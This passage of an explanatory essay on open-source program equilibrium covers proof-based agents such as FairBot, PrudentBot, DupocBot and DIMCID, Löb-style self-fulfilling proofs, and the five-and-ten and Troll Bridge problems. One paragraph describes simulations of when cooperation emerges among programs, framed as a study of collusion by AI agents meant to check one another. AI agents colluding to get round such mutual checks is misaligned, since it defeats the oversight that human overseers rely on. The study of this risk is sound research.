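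FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. They prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

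PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that this search fails, but PA can't, because the failure would imply that PA is consistent and PA can't prove its own consistency.

### Cooperation with a limited search

Critch and colleagues call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* calls it DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with it. By the bounded theorem, two DupocBots cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch proves the same result for a wide class of different programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, provided each program's limit on proof length allows extra length for the other's code.

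The result extends to programs that choose their actions partly at random. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, the probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

They also consider CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. If they provably defect, they find the proof and defect, so the bounded theorem implies that they do defect. The argument is the same as for the five-and-ten agent, with "defects" in place of "takes the five".

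The outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* solved it using a symmetry. The paper's axioms treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also exchanges DupocBot and CupodBot, so they must take opposite actions against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

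The formalization settles 69 of the 78 pairings among the paper's twelve main programs. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that another program's search fails, and it may have to be longer than the failed search itself. The length of such proofs also matters for a PrudentBot that uses one limit for both of its tests. Two of these PrudentBots cooperate with each other if the proofs fit within the limit, and defect otherwise. Barasz and colleagues had said that all their theorems hold for limited searches "with the right parameters", and a longer limit for the second test might be one way to choose those parameters.

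The paper also simulated populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. In further simulations, each program had only partial information about which opponent it faced, and cooperation appeared abruptly as that information improved. At one level of caution, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the programs had 47% of the information needed to identify an opponent, and full cooperation became possible at 48%. The paper studies this because cooperation among AI agents that are supposed to check one another would be collusion, so whether such cooperation is good depends on what the programs cooperate to do.

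### Separating the good proofs from the bad ones

If agents ignored every self-fulfilling proof, the five-and-ten agent would take the ten, but two FairBots would defect and get 1 each instead of 2. The three cases have a common form:

| Case | Sentence that PA proves | Why a proof of it would make it true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | The five gives 5 and the ten gives 0 | The agent takes the five, so the claim about the ten is true because its "if" part is false | 5 instead of 10 |
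| Troll Bridge | If the agent crosses, it gets −10 | The agent would then cross only if PA were inconsistent | 0 instead of 10 |
| Two FairBots | Both programs cooperate | Each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates | 2 each instead of 1 |

A ban is difficult even to state. One can't ban every sentence φ for which PA proves □φ → φ, because PA proves this whenever it proves φ, so the ban would cover even 2+2=4. The ban would have to apply to particular proofs, but PA can also prove without Löb's theorem that two DupocBots cooperate, by following their whole run. That proof is too long for the programs to find.

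The symmetry between DupocBot and CupodBot also rules out tests that depend only on a proof's logical form. Swapping the two actions turns a proof that two DupocBots cooperate into an equally long proof that two CupodBots defect, so such a test must accept both proofs or reject both. To separate them, a test must depend on which outcome is better or on how the program uses the proof.

A more promising test is how the program uses the proof. Critch and colleagues define two programs that each look for a proof of an "if" statement. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate". DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". When CIMCIC finds its proof, it makes the first half of its statement true by cooperating, so the other program cooperates too. When DIMCID finds its proof, it makes the first half false by defecting, so the outcome doesn't show whether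 cooperating would have led the other program to defect.

They gave it as an easy exercise that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* proves this wrong. If DIMCID provably defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" is also provable, because its first half is provably false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. By the bounded theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once k is large enough. DIMCID and DupocBot both defect against each other, so DIMCID gets a payoff of 1, while CooperateBot gets 2 against DupocBot.

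This suggests a rule that an agent may use a proof about an action as a reason to take that action, but never as a reason to reject it. The rule excludes DIMCID, as well as Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent, which takes the five because of a claim about the ten. It still allows cooperation, since two CIMCICs cooperate with each other and CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot. The rule seems principled to me because an agent that follows it can always check the proved claim against what happens.

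However, modal UDT already follows this rule and still doesn't cross the troll's bridge. It takes the stream because it can prove that the stream gives 0 and can't prove that crossing gives 10, not because of the proof that crossing gives −10.

Eisenstat's objection to backward reasoning suggests a different rule, which would forbid inferring from an action what the agent's search must have found. This would exclude the Troll Bridge proof, which starts by assuming that the agent crosses and reasons back to why. It would allow the FairBot proof, which only reasons forward from what the programs can prove to what they do. But the five-and-ten proof also reasons forward, so the rule wouldn't exclude it.

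Together, the two rules would accept FairBot's proof and reject the other two. The rule against backward reasoning still has no general definition, for the reasons Eisenstat gave for doubting that mathematical facts have a causal order. Even if it had one, it would only remove modal UDT's proof that crossing is bad. To cross, the agent would still need a reason to think the bridge is safe, such as an axiom that PA is consistent or experience of earlier crossings.
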